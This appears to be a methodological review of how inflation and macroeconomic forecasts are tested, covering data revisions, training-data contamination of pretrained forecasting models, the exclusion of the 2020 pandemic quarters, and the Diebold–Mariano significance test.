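Suppose output is 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104 in five successive quarters, and an economist estimates sustainable output by fitting a straight line to the data. The line fits exactly, so the estimated gap between actual and sustainable output in the fifth quarter is zero. Output then falls to 103, 102, 101 and 100. The best-fitting line through all nine quarters is flat at 101.8, which changes the estimated gap in the fifth quarter to 2.2. In a Phillips curve with a coefficient of 0.3 on the gap, the revised estimate adds 0.7 points to the inflation forecast for that quarter, while the original estimate adds nothing. If the boom did raise inflation,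 a test that uses the revised gap makes the Phillips curve look more accurate than it could have been at the time.

Revised gaps also make the estimated coefficient more accurate. Random errors in a predictor push its least-squares coefficient towards zero. If the errors in the real-time gap have the same variance as the gap itself, the estimated coefficient is half what it would be without them.

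The ordinary Phillips curves in the Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN) study use the Congressional Budget Office's output gap. The CBO's method is far more elaborate than fitting a straight line, but its estimates for the most recent quarters also change as later data arrive. Goulet Coulombe concedes that the final estimate of a gap can be very different from the one available at the time. HNN estimates its own gap only from quarters before the forecast origin, so its lead over these regressions may be understated. It is uncertain by how much, because HNN's employment and output series are revised figures too. The CBO gap does not affect HNN's comparison with the AR(4) or the ten-year mean, which use only past inflation.

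### Eight models on first-release and revised data

Agyekum and Obese measured the effect of revisions by running the same eight inflation models on two versions of the data. In the real-time version, each month's row holds the figures public on the day that month's CPI came out. In the other, it holds today's figures. Both versions use the revised year-over-year CPI inflation rate as the outcome. This gives the real-time version only a little hindsight, since CPI revisions are small.

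The models can use up to nine inputs: current inflation and two lags, the unemployment rate, the unemployment gap, payroll growth, GDP growth, inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, and the spread between ten-year and two-year Treasury yields. The Phillips curve uses only current inflation and the unemployment gap. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points under monthly refitting, with the first-release result before the revised one.

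| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| AR(1) | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.38 / 1.38 | 2.01 / 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Linear regression on all nine inputs | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
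| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |
| Support vector regression | 1.12 / 1.05 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.67 |

The random walk, the AR(1) and the Phillips curve each have almost the same errors on both versions of the data. For the Phillips curve, this is partly because the researchers define the gap as the unemployment rate minus its average over the previous 60 months. Calculating that gap requires no later data, and the unemployment rate changes little after publication. The experiment therefore shows that a Phillips curve can avoid hindsight, but it doesn't show how much using the Congressional Budget Office's gap improves the curve's forecasts.

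Agyekum and Obese conclude that the differences are generally small and not statistically significant. The test results support this conclusion, but at twelve months the linear regression on all nine inputs had a 22% higher RMSE on first-release data than on revised data, which is a large difference. At that horizon, the regression was slightly more accurate than the random forest on revised data but clearly less accurate on first-release data.

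### Are the first releases right?

Forecasts made with real-time data may look less accurate partly because of an error in the data. The table shows how many percentage points each series' year-over-year growth rate changed between its first release and the latest figure.

| Series | Average number of revisions per observation | Mean revision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 5.0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
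| Payroll employment | 12.9 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| PCE price index | 10.7 | +1.44 | 3.18 |
| Real GDP | 10.3 | −1.76 | 4.51 |

PCE inflation has averaged only about 2% a year since 2000, so revisions with a standard deviation of 3.2 points are hard to believe. The GDP figure is also suspicious. Carriero and colleagues cite an average absolute revision of a little over one point for annualized quarterly GDP growth, and revisions to year-over-year growth should be smaller.

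A likely cause is a change of base year. The BEA sets its price index to 100 in a base year and moves that year forward about every five years. Suppose the index was 120 a year ago and prices have since risen 3%, to 123.6. If the BEA has since adopted a later base year, in which prices were 8% higher than in the old one, it publishes 114.44. Dividing that by the 120 published a year earlier gives inflation of −4.6%. Real GDP growth looks too fast, because the BEA now values output at the higher prices of the later year.

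The signs and sizes of the revisions in the table fit this explanation. The final figures are higher than the first releases for PCE inflation and lower for GDP growth. If the first-release inflation rate were 8.5 points too low in one month out of six and exact in the others, the mean revision would be 1.4 points and the standard deviation 3.2. A change of base year every five years would distort a similar share of months, 12 out of 60. Revisions of this size don't appear in payroll employment, which is a count of jobs, or in the CPI, which has kept the same base period throughout.

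The paper does not make clear whether its growth rates mix base years. Agyekum and Obese write that year-over-year rates avoid base-year jumps, which is true only if both figures come from the same vintage. One of their formulas takes all the figures in a data row as of a single date, which would meet that condition. But they also describe the real-time data as each observation at its first release, which would mix base years. They link the largest GDP revision, 15.1 points, to the BEA's 2023 update of the national accounts.

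If base years are mixed, the study overstates how much accuracy forecasters lose by having only first-release data. A false inflation reading of −4.6% directly shifts the linear regression's forecast, whereas a tree only groups that month with other low readings. That would explain why the regression's forecasts worsened most.

False jumps in the real-time PCE series would also undermine the paper's most striking result, which is based on SHAP values, a measure of how much each input moves a model's forecasts. On revised data, the random forest relied on PCE inflation more than on any other input, with an average effect of 0.78 points at three months. On first-release data, the effect was 0.04, and the forest relied on current CPI inflation instead. Agyekum and Obese attribute the importance of PCE inflation largely to hindsight. But a forest would also ignore a series full of false jumps,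 and real-time PCE inflation without those jumps might be nearly as useful as the revised series.

### The gradient boosting result

Gradient boosting at six months on first-release data gives the best result for machine learning, with an RMSE of 0.907 compared with 1.400 for the Phillips curve. A 35% reduction would be very large for inflation, but the difference is only weakly significant, with a Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.097. Of the twelve comparisons between a machine-learning model and the Phillips curve, this is the only one with a p-value below 0.10, and chance alone would produce about one if the models were equally accurate.

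The number of forecasts is unclear. The results tables list 206 forecasts at this horizon and 208 at three months, but Agyekum and Obese mention roughly 150 monthly refits. These numbers would fit together if about 208 months of data were available and the first 60 were used only for estimation. The test would then start no earlier than 2012, and the inflation surge would count for more in the results than the tables suggest.

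The possible leak of outcomes described earlier also matters more with a year-over-year target. Agyekum and Obese state that no model had observed the outcome it was forecasting, but a model could still have been trained on a nearly identical one. For a six-month forecast made in March 2022, the outcome is inflation in September 2022. The row for February 2022 has August's inflation as its outcome, which shares eleven of its twelve monthly price changes with September's, and the rate was about 8.2% in both months. A model fitted on every row before March 2022 would therefore have been trained on almost the same value it was forecasting. Because the paper is unclear on whether the fits excluded such rows, the 35% gain is weak evidence for boosting.

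### Pretrained models that may have seen the outcomes

A researcher can check every row of training data for a model fitted at each forecast origin. This isn't possible with a time-series foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge collection of series and then used to forecast new ones without further fitting. If the collection included US inflation up to 2023, a forecast with an origin in 2020 comes from parameters already adjusted to fit the later surge in inflation. Carriero and colleagues call this temporal contamination and distinguish it from revision bias, which arises when a model is trained on figures that agencies published only after the forecast origin.

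Contamination seems to be common. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models and found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

Outsiders mostly have to trust developers about what a model was trained on. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, ask contributors to report whether any part of a task's dataset was in a model's training data. They consider this the only practical option, since detecting the overlap automatically is an unsolved problem. Their rule does not count training on the same data at another frequency as leakage. This is a large gap for economic series, because monthly CPI figures contain all the information in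 the quarterly ones.

### MACROCAST: training without real outcomes

One remedy is to pretrain on artificial data, as with TabPFN. Carriero and colleagues did this with MACROCAST, using about ten million simulated series with trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and other patterns, none taken from real economic data. The network has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Amazon's Chronos-2.

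They then adapt the network to the US economy at each monthly vintage of FRED-MD from August 1999 to December 2024:

1. Load the vintage as published that month.
2. Estimate a factor model, several vector autoregressions and a separate autoregression for each series on it.
3. Simulate artificial economies from these models, and build others by joining randomly chosen blocks of the vintage's own data. This gives 2,100 panels of 400 months each.
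4. Fine-tune the pretrained network on random pieces of these panels, and forecast all the series up to twelve months ahead.

The fine-tuning uses nothing published after the vintage. The researchers score each forecast against the vintage released about six months after the month being forecast. By then, revisions have replaced the least reliable early estimates, but the figures do not include changes made many years later.

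MACROCAST had a lower RMSE than an AR(1) in about 80% of series-horizon combinations, across 123 series, but the typical gain was small. The median relative RMSE was 0.971 at one month, 0.987 at three, 0.992 at six and 0.995 at twelve. The gain was much larger for payroll employment, with a relative RMSE of 0.75 at one month and 0.90 at twelve. For the unemployment rate and industrial production, MACROCAST matched the AR(1) a year ahead.

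For the 18 price series, the network's median gain was about 4% at one month and almost nothing at longer horizons. A better univariate benchmark could remove even the 4%. The target is the change in monthly inflation, which follows an MA(1) under UC-SV with constant variances. With θ = 0.6, an MA(1) has an RMSE about 4% below that of an AR(1) fitted to the same changes.

For employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate, the gains were largest around the 2008–2009 crisis. In the calm years before and after it, the AR(1) was hard to beat. MACROCAST did worse than the AR(1) on the federal funds rate when the Federal Reserve raised it in 2022 and 2023. All these results exclude forecasts for the first half of 2020.

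Carriero and colleagues acknowledge two small departures from a real-time test. The transformations and the list of excluded series come from research on the full revised sample, and other researchers designed the artificial-data generators with hindsight about what works. Neither departure gives the network future values, but no simulated real-time test can entirely remove this kind of hindsight.

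Chronos-2's training data could include the test period, because Amazon released the model in 2025. Yet its median relative RMSE, 0.977 at one month and 0.996 at twelve, was very close to MACROCAST's. If it had memorised much of the data, its lead over the AR(1) should have been far larger. The exception is housing, where its median relative RMSE at twelve months was 0.76, against 0.92 for MACROCAST. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's broader training data may explain part of that advantage. Contamination could also explain it, and the test cannot separate the two.

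### TimesFM-3 on data from 2025 and 2026

The other remedy is to test a model on months after its training data end. Google released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters, on 31 August 2026. Its documented real-world training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023 and search trends up to the end of 2022.

Ebrahim and colleagues used it to forecast 101 FRED-MD series for the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, given the 240 months up to December 2024. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute scaled error (MASE). This is the forecast's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error, in the past data, of a forecast that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Lower scores are better.

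| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Mean MASE from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA with automatic choice of lags | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.722 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.756 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.808 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.857 |
| Same month a year earlier | 0.896 | 0.664 | 1.145 |

The automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, but TimesFM-3's errors differed significantly only from those of the rule that repeats last year's value. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the fall in short-term interest rates in 2024. The median errors are much closer.

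Amazon released Chronos-2 shortly before November 2025, so the data after that month could not have been in its training set. Its forecasts for that period were still less accurate than the ARIMA's. Google released TimesFM-3 two months after the test period ended, so the same check is not possible. The claim that its training data excluded the outcomes therefore depends on the developers' description of that data, part of which is synthetic and not fully documented.

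Ebrahim and colleagues start all their forecasts from December 2024, so one unexpected turn in the economy affects many of the 101 series at once, and the series provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. They used a single vintage, from August 2026, so every method received figures for late 2024 that already included later revisions. They forecast the levels of the series, such as the price index itself, so their results are weak evidence of how well TimesFM-3 would forecast inflation.

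They also generated 7,200 artificial series, which no model could have seen. On series with at least four years of monthly data and a seasonal pattern that an ARIMA can represent exactly, the automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. Across all types of series, however, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in some case. The pretrained model's advantage was that it avoided very bad forecasts, and this held only for horizons of up to about two years.

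### Language models

Language models can also use information from after the forecast date, and this is harder to check because their training text includes news reports, central bank documents and later commentary. Asking a model to forecast 2021 inflation as if it were 2020 does not remove what it learned from text written in 2022. Shchur and colleagues note that researchers still cannot reliably detect whether a particular dataset was in a language model's training data.

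Carriero and colleagues cite a study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) in which a language model's inflation forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. Showing that the model would have beaten the survey in real time requires forecasts for months after its training data end. This evidence accumulates slowly because three years of recorded forecasts, each for inflation over the following year, contain only three that do not overlap.

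## Leaving crisis periods out

US GDP fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by almost as much in the third. No earlier quarterly change in the data, which begin in 1947, had been much larger than 4%. A researcher whose test covers 2020 has to decide whether to fit the models on such quarters and whether to count the forecast errors made in them. Only the first decision affects the forecasts themselves, since the second is about how to measure their accuracy.

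### How one quarter decides a ranking

Suppose a model is off by 1.8 points in each of 54 ordinary quarters and its benchmark is off by 2.0. In one crisis quarter, the model is off by 12 points and the benchmark by 6.

| | Model | Benchmark | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors, 54 ordinary quarters | 175 | 216 | 0.90 |
| Squared error, crisis quarter | 144 | 36 | |
| All 55 quarters | 319 | 252 | 1.125 |

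Including the crisis quarter moves the model's RMSE from 10% below the benchmark's to 12.5% above it. Its squared error is on average 0.76 lower than the benchmark's in an ordinary quarter, but 108 higher in the crisis quarter. The model would need about 142 ordinary quarters, more than 35 years, to offset that. If the model and the benchmark had swapped their crisis errors, the model's relative RMSE over all 55 quarters would be 0.77.

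Much of this comes from squaring the errors. The relative mean absolute error over all 55 quarters is 0.96, so the model still beats the benchmark on that measure. Chi and colleagues report results under both absolute and squared errors for this reason. But a central bank may well care more about one 12-point miss than about twelve 1-point misses, in which case squared error is the better measure.

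### Dropping by target date or by forecast origin

At a four-quarter horizon, the crisis quarter (the second quarter of 2020) appears in two forecasts. It is the target of the forecast made in the second quarter of 2019 and the starting point of the forecast for the second quarter of 2021.

Dropping forecasts by target date removes the forecast made in 2019 for the crisis quarter. No data available in 2019 pointed to a pandemic, so every method missed by a similar amount. Similar errors mostly pull the relative RMSE towards 1. If both methods in the example had erred by 12 in the crisis quarter, the relative RMSE would be 0.94 instead of 0.90.

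Dropping crisis periods by forecast origin removes the forecasts made from crisis data. These forecasts can differ greatly across methods, because each method responds differently to inputs far outside its sample. A ten-year mean hardly moves, while a network with employment and production among its inputs may forecast a collapse in prices.

Researchers can leave out a crisis by dropping either the forecasts that target it or the forecasts made during it. The periods these two rules exclude differ by one quarter at a one-quarter horizon and by a year at a four-quarter horizon, so a researcher who drops only the targets in 2020 still scores four-quarter forecasts made at the worst point of the crisis.

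### What crisis quarters do to an estimate

Suppose an economist fits an AR(1) to 200 quarters of growth, measured as deviations from its average. The standard deviation is 3 and the estimated coefficient is 0.3. Growth is then average for a quarter, 30 points below average in the next, 30 above in the one after, and average again. This adds three rows to the sample:

| Growth in one quarter | Growth in the next |
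|---|---|
| 0 | −30 |
| −30 | +30 |
| +30 | 0 |

With these rows included, the coefficient is

(540 − 900) / (1,800 + 900 + 900) = −0.10

Three of the 203 rows have reversed the estimate's sign. Removing only the two rows with an extreme outcome gives an estimate of 0.20, because the last row still has an extreme predictor. The economist has to drop all three to recover 0.3. Models with more lags lose more rows. In an AR(4), each quarter appears once as an outcome and four times as a lag, and in HNN each quarter stays in the eight-quarter moving averages for two years.

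Econometricians developed several ways to handle extreme observations in vector autoregressions (VARs), in which each variable depends on the past values of all of them. The simplest is to drop those observations. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song did this in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020). They left their pre-pandemic model of eleven monthly and quarterly US series unchanged and excluded only a few months of extreme data from the estimation. Its forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

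Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri keep the observations but give them less weight, in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2020). They multiply the model's usual errors by a scale factor s(t):

y(t) = c + B₁·y(t−1) + … + Bₚ·y(t−p) + s(t)·e(t)

The factor s is 1 until February 2020. It takes a separate estimated value in each of March, April and May, then shrinks back towards 1 at an estimated rate. Each row in effect gets a weight of 1/s². If s is 10 for the three crisis rows in the example, the coefficient is 0.29, almost the same as without them.

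Lenza and Primiceri conclude that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but not for forecasting, because the model then greatly understates uncertainty about the future. Their method needs a known starting date for the crisis. It also applies the same factor to every variable, which is a strong assumption when employment moved by dozens of its usual standard deviations and consumer prices by only a few.

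Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens need neither a date nor a common factor in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2021). A BVAR is a VAR estimated with Bayesian methods. Their error for variable j is

√λⱼ(t) · oⱼ(t) · e(t)

The variance λ drifts slowly, as in UC-SV. The outlier term o is 1 in most months, but with a small probability takes a value between 2 and 20 for a single month. Without that term, the model treats an extreme month as a lasting rise in volatility and makes its forecast ranges too wide for a long time afterwards. Adding the term made the ranges much less sensitive to the extreme data, and in earlier periods the forecasts were at least as good as those made without it.

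Dropping rows works for any machine-learning model. Lenza and Primiceri's scaling would also be easy to apply, because most forest, boosting and network software accepts row weights. The outlier model is harder to apply because it relies on Bayesian computation.

### The rules in use

| Study | Left out of estimation | Left out of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| HNN | Everything after 2019 in the analysis of the components; no exclusion mentioned for the forecast test | Targets in 2020, plus the first half of 2021 for four-quarter forecasts |
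| LGB+ | First quarter of 2020 to second quarter of 2021 | 2020 for inflation, housing starts and the term spread; 2020 and 2021 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production |
| MACROCAST | No exclusion mentioned; one of its data simulators clips extreme values | Targets from January to June 2020 |

For HNN, Goulet Coulombe combines both scoring rules. He excludes the 2020 targets, and for four-quarter forecasts he also excludes the first two quarters of 2021, because those forecasts were made in the first half of 2020. The network's forecasts extended the slump a year ahead as if it were a very large but otherwise ordinary fall in demand.

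Of the surge, only the third quarter of 2021 remains in the year-ahead results, or the third and fourth quarters if the test runs to the end of that year. The year-ahead lead over the AR(4) therefore comes almost entirely from before the pandemic.

### HNN with 2020 included

Goulet Coulombe charts the errors with and without 2020, and links the good results for all three inflation targets to leaving that year out. He writes that, over the whole test, the network's forecasts after the slump of early 2020 were so far below actual inflation that they offset its success in 2021. They hurt the results much less for core inflation. For the year-ahead target, none of the models that use real activity did well in 2020 or most of 2021.

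Without 2020, HNN's RMSE was 10% to 25% below the AR(4)'s, but one large miss could easily have cancelled that gain. In the one-quarter test, a 15% lead over the 51 remaining quarters would disappear if HNN made one error almost four times the AR(4)'s typical error in a quarter when the AR(4)'s own error was typical.

During the pandemic, the data on employment and production were unprecedented, but inflation was not. US consumer prices fell at an annual rate of about 3% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at about 5% in the third. They had fallen at about 9% in late 2008, which the test still includes. The activity component alone accounts for the plunge in the network's forecast. An autoregression uses no employment or production data, so the pandemic hardly disturbed it.

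### MACROCAST and its benchmark

Carriero and colleagues drop six of about 300 target months for every method and horizon. They still count forecasts made in the spring of 2020 for July onwards.

Their AR(1) benchmark has a problem separate from the scoring rule. They fit it by least squares on an expanding window and don't mention excluding crisis periods. Between 1960 and 2019, monthly payroll growth had a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point, so its squared deviations add up to about 45. April 2020, when payrolls fell by about 14%, adds almost 200. The estimated coefficient then depends mainly on the 2% rise the next month. By this rough calculation, it falls from perhaps 0.6 to about 0.1, and from then on the benchmark forecasts nearly average job growth whatever happened the month before.

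MACROCAST simulates its training data by rejoining blocks of past data, and it clips values more than 25 median absolute deviations from the median. April 2020 exceeds that limit several times over, so the clipping gives the network some protection from the pandemic data. Part of its 25% gain on payroll employment one month ahead may therefore come from the pandemic having made the benchmark worse. The pandemic can't explain the whole gain, because the network's widest lead on employment came in 2008–2009.

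### LGB+ after 2020

Goulet Coulombe tests LGB+ separately on the years before and after the pandemic. The later test ends in the first quarter of 2025. The table gives its RMSEs relative to the AR(4) at one, two and four quarters ahead.

| Target | Random forest | Plain boosting | LGB+ | LGBᴬ+ | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.43 / 1.89 / 1.45 | 1.51 / 2.91 / 1.46 | 1.39 / 1.69 / 1.56 | 1.41 / 1.31 / 1.16 | 1.15 / 0.92 / 0.49 |
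| GDP | 1.06 / 1.21 / 0.65 | 1.40 / 1.29 / 0.88 | 1.07 / 1.17 / 0.61 | 1.13 / 1.25 / 0.56 | 1.20 / 1.31 / 0.76 |
| Industrial production | 1.06 / 0.95 / 1.12 | 1.28 / 2.00 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.97 | 1.69 / 1.61 / 1.59 | 0.89 / 0.78 / 0.68 |
| Housing starts | 0.91 / 0.96 / 1.13 | 0.95 / 1.10 / 1.44 | 0.96 / 1.13 / 1.27 | 0.83 / 1.15 / 1.45 | 0.84 / 0.99 / 1.15 |
| Term spread (change) | 0.98 / 1.00 / 1.19 | 1.21 / 1.04 / 1.20 | 0.80 / 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 1.12 | – |

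The reversal is sharpest for unemployment. Goulet Coulombe compares ten methods, including the survey, with the AR(4) at three horizons. The methods beat the AR(4) in 24 of the 30 cases before the pandemic and in five afterwards.

The flexible models wrongly forecast a recession. Production of nondurable materials had fallen sharply before past recessions, and it fell again after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, but no recession followed. Plain boosting forecast a large jump in unemployment, and LGB+ a smaller one. The expected slowdown in housing starts did happen, and LGBᴬ+ forecast them 17% better than the AR(4) one quarter ahead. But according to the study, building permits, by far the best predictor before 2020, made the housing forecasts worse afterwards.

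### How the benchmark distorts the ratios

A relative RMSE can change because the model's accuracy changed or because the benchmark's did, so a model can look better when the benchmark gets worse. If a model's RMSE doubles from 2 to 4 while the benchmark's rises from 2.5 to 8, the ratio improves from 0.80 to 0.50 even though the model's forecasts have become less accurate.

The GDP forecasts four quarters ahead fit this description. In the later period nine of the ten methods beat the AR(4), most by 30% or more, whereas before the pandemic none beat it by more than 8%. If the test dates refer to the quarter being forecast, as they seem to, the AR(4) forecast for the first quarter of 2022 used growth in the four quarters to early 2021, including the record fall and rebound. Even a coefficient of 0.1 on a quarter in which GDP fell at an annual rate of about 30% lowers the forecast by 3 percentage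 points.

Two other results support this explanation. The random forest's relative RMSE was 0.65 but its relative mean absolute error was 0.94, which suggests that the AR(4) made a few very large errors rather than many moderate ones. The only method that failed to beat the AR(4) was a factor regression that uses the same four lags without a penalty. The AR(4) still used 2020 data as inputs after the 2020 and 2021 targets were dropped.

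Unemployment one quarter ahead is the opposite case. Goulet Coulombe describes unemployment and industrial production as variables for which the AR(4) itself collapsed, and links the other models' high ratios to a small denominator. But a benchmark that collapses has large errors, which increase the denominator and lower the ratios. Ratios of 1.4 and above mean that the AR(4) did well. After early 2022 the quarterly unemployment rate rarely moved by more than 0.2 points, so a forecast of little change was nearly always close. If the AR(4)'s RMSE was 0.10 points, a ratio of 1.4 means an RMSE of 0.14, a difference smaller than the rounding of the published rate. Plain boosting's ratio of 2.91 at two quarters probably reflects a real failure, but the RMSE in percentage points is needed to distinguish such a failure from a negligible difference.

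The ratios in each row still rank the methods correctly at that horizon, because they all have the same denominator, the AR(4)'s RMSE. The RMSE of LGB+ (ratio 1.39) was 8% below that of plain boosting (1.51), regardless of how accurate the AR(4) was.

### The case for exclusion and the case against

The argument for leaving 2020 out is that the model's error that year is not evidence of its quality in any other year. HNN had no input for a lockdown, or for the government payments that kept household incomes up while people stopped working. Both were widely known by the spring of 2020. A central bank forecaster would have recognised why the model forecast steep deflation and replaced the number, so scoring the raw forecast tests a procedure that nobody would have followed.

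The main objection is that forecasts matter most in crises. A method that has to be set aside in a slump is less useful than one that works throughout, and its score should reflect that. The gains from machine learning are also often largest around downturns, as MACROCAST's were, so removing 2008–2009 as well as 2020 would remove much of the evidence for machine learning.

The researchers also chose which periods to exclude after they had results. All three studies drop 2020 but keep 2008–2009, when the banking system nearly failed. There may be good reasons for the difference, but none of the researchers states a rule that could have been used in advance to exclude one period and keep the other.

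The appeal to judgement is also weak because a forecaster who can override bad forecasts can override good ones too. In early 2021 professional forecasters expected inflation of about 2% over the following year, and many of them would probably have rejected HNN's forecasts of more than 4% as a product of strange data. A fair test of the network with human supervision must apply the same supervision in 2021.

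The choice of which periods to leave out matters a great deal for HNN, because its failure in 2020 and its success in 2021 have a common source. Goulet Coulombe traces the jump in its expectations component to producer prices, which accelerated more in the third quarter of 2020, during the rebound from the lockdowns, than in any quarter since 1960. The network responds strongly to extreme inputs, which hurt its forecasts in 2020 and helped them in 2021. A test that drops 2020 but keeps 2021 therefore counts the gains from that sensitivity but not the errors. A strict rule based on forecast origin would also drop the one-quarter forecast for early 2021, because it used data up to the end of 2020.

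### Whether HNN's variance forecast gave a warning

Goulet Coulombe replies that the network could have identified its own bad forecasts. He adds a hemisphere that predicts the typical size of the error, σ, and trains the whole network to minimise

Σ [(π − f)² / σ + σ]

where f is the inflation forecast. If errors in some kind of quarter are typically 2 points, setting σ to 1 gives a loss of 4 + 1 = 5, setting it to 4 gives 1 + 4 = 5, and setting it to 2 gives 2 + 2 = 4. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the errors. σ is the product of a slow-moving function of the date and a function of the economic data, so it can rise as soon as the data turn strange. In UC-SV and the outlier models, volatility rises only after a large error has occurred.

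With training data ending in 2019, the predicted σ for the third and fourth quarters of 2020 was far above its previous peaks, which came during the inflation spirals of the 1970s. By the first quarter of 2021, σ had fallen back, and the band within one σ of the forecast lay entirely above 2%. In early 2009, the band had also widened in time to include the outcomes that the central forecast missed.

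The two worst forecasts each had a σ above the highest value in the estimation sample, which is evidence that a user would have known to distrust them. A rule that discards any such forecast would have removed both, and applying it would not have required knowing how inflation turned out.

The warning doesn't justify the exclusion as Goulet Coulombe applied it, though. It covers two quarters, while the scoring leaves out four, or six for the year-ahead target. The evidence is for inflation one quarter ahead, and a network that estimates low variance for next quarter can still be badly wrong about next year. Goulet Coulombe also added the variance hemisphere after the pandemic had begun, when the value of a warning in 2020 was already obvious.

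A central bank that discards the network's forecast after a warning still needs another forecast, and the test should score that replacement. In the example at the start of this section, a forecaster who switches to the benchmark in the crisis quarter has a relative RMSE of 0.915 over all 55 quarters, which keeps most of the 10% gain.

Another way to give credit for the warning is to score σ together with the forecast. A common score for this is

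ln σ + e² / (2σ²)

where e is the error and lower is better. If the model in the example errs by 12 but had predicted a σ of 12, it scores 2.98 in the crisis quarter. A benchmark that errs by 6 with a σ of 2 scores 5.19. The less accurate forecast wins because it came with an honest range. A benchmark with its own changing variance, such as UC-SV, would be harder to beat this way.

### Reporting that satisfies both sides

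A study that reports scores with and without the crisis side by side is useful both to readers who want the crisis included and to those who don't. Goulet Coulombe's HNN charts do this, and so do Chen and Wang in their test of transformers. The RMSEs should be in percentage points as well as ratios, so that readers can see changes in the benchmark's error.

The researcher should state which target dates and forecast origins the exclusion rule removes, and apply the rule to every method and to any earlier episode that meets the same definition. If the network's estimation sample omits the pandemic, the autoregression's should too.

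A running total of the difference in squared errors makes most of the dispute unnecessary:

D(t) = Σ [benchmark error² − model error²], summed up to quarter t

In the example, D rises by 0.76 a quarter, reaching 41 after 54 quarters. If the crisis quarter comes last, D then falls to −67. A reader can see both the steady gain and the single loss, and decide how much the loss should count. Carriero and colleagues publish a similar measure, the ratio of MACROCAST's RMSE to the AR(1)'s over each successive 12 months. For all five of the series they examine closely, the more accurate model changes repeatedly.

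## Testing whether a difference in accuracy is real

In the 51 quarters before the pandemic, HNN's one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts had an RMSE 11% below the autoregression's. Two equally good methods would also differ over 51 quarters, because one would be luckier. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap that large.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced the standard test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each date, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's:

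d(t) = [benchmark error(t)]² − [model error(t)]²

A positive d means the model's forecast was closer than the benchmark's. The null hypothesis is that d averages zero in the long run. If the differences were independent, their average over n forecasts, d̄, would have variance v₀/n, where v₀ is the variance of d.

Forecasts several periods ahead overlap, which makes the differences dependent. A two-quarter forecast made in the first quarter and another made in the second both miss a shock that arrives in the third. Errors from good h-step forecasts can therefore be correlated up to h − 1 periods apart, but no further. Diebold and Mariano add those correlations to the variance:

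DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = v₀ + 2·(v₁ + … + vₕ₋₁)

Here vₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM follows roughly a standard normal distribution in large samples, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In small samples the test rejects too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold (1997) therefore multiply DM by

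√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and compare the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Agyekum applies this correction to the Canadian forecasts. With 45 forecasts twelve months ahead, it shrinks the statistic by about a quarter.

Suppose two methods each make eight forecasts two quarters ahead:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
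| Benchmark error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The average difference is 2, v₀ is 2.75 and v₁ is 1.25. Ignoring the overlap gives a statistic of 2 / √(2.75/8) = 3.41. Including it gives V = 5.25 and DM = 2.47, which is still significant under the normal distribution. The small-sample factor of 0.81 reduces the statistic to 2.00. This is below the 5% critical value of 2.36 for seven degrees of freedom, so the result is not significant (p = 0.09), even though the model's RMSE is 48% below the benchmark's.

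Researchers also differ in how they estimate V. Some let the number of covariances grow with the sample size instead of fixing it at h − 1, which tends to give a larger variance and a smaller statistic, as Sebastian Lerch and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

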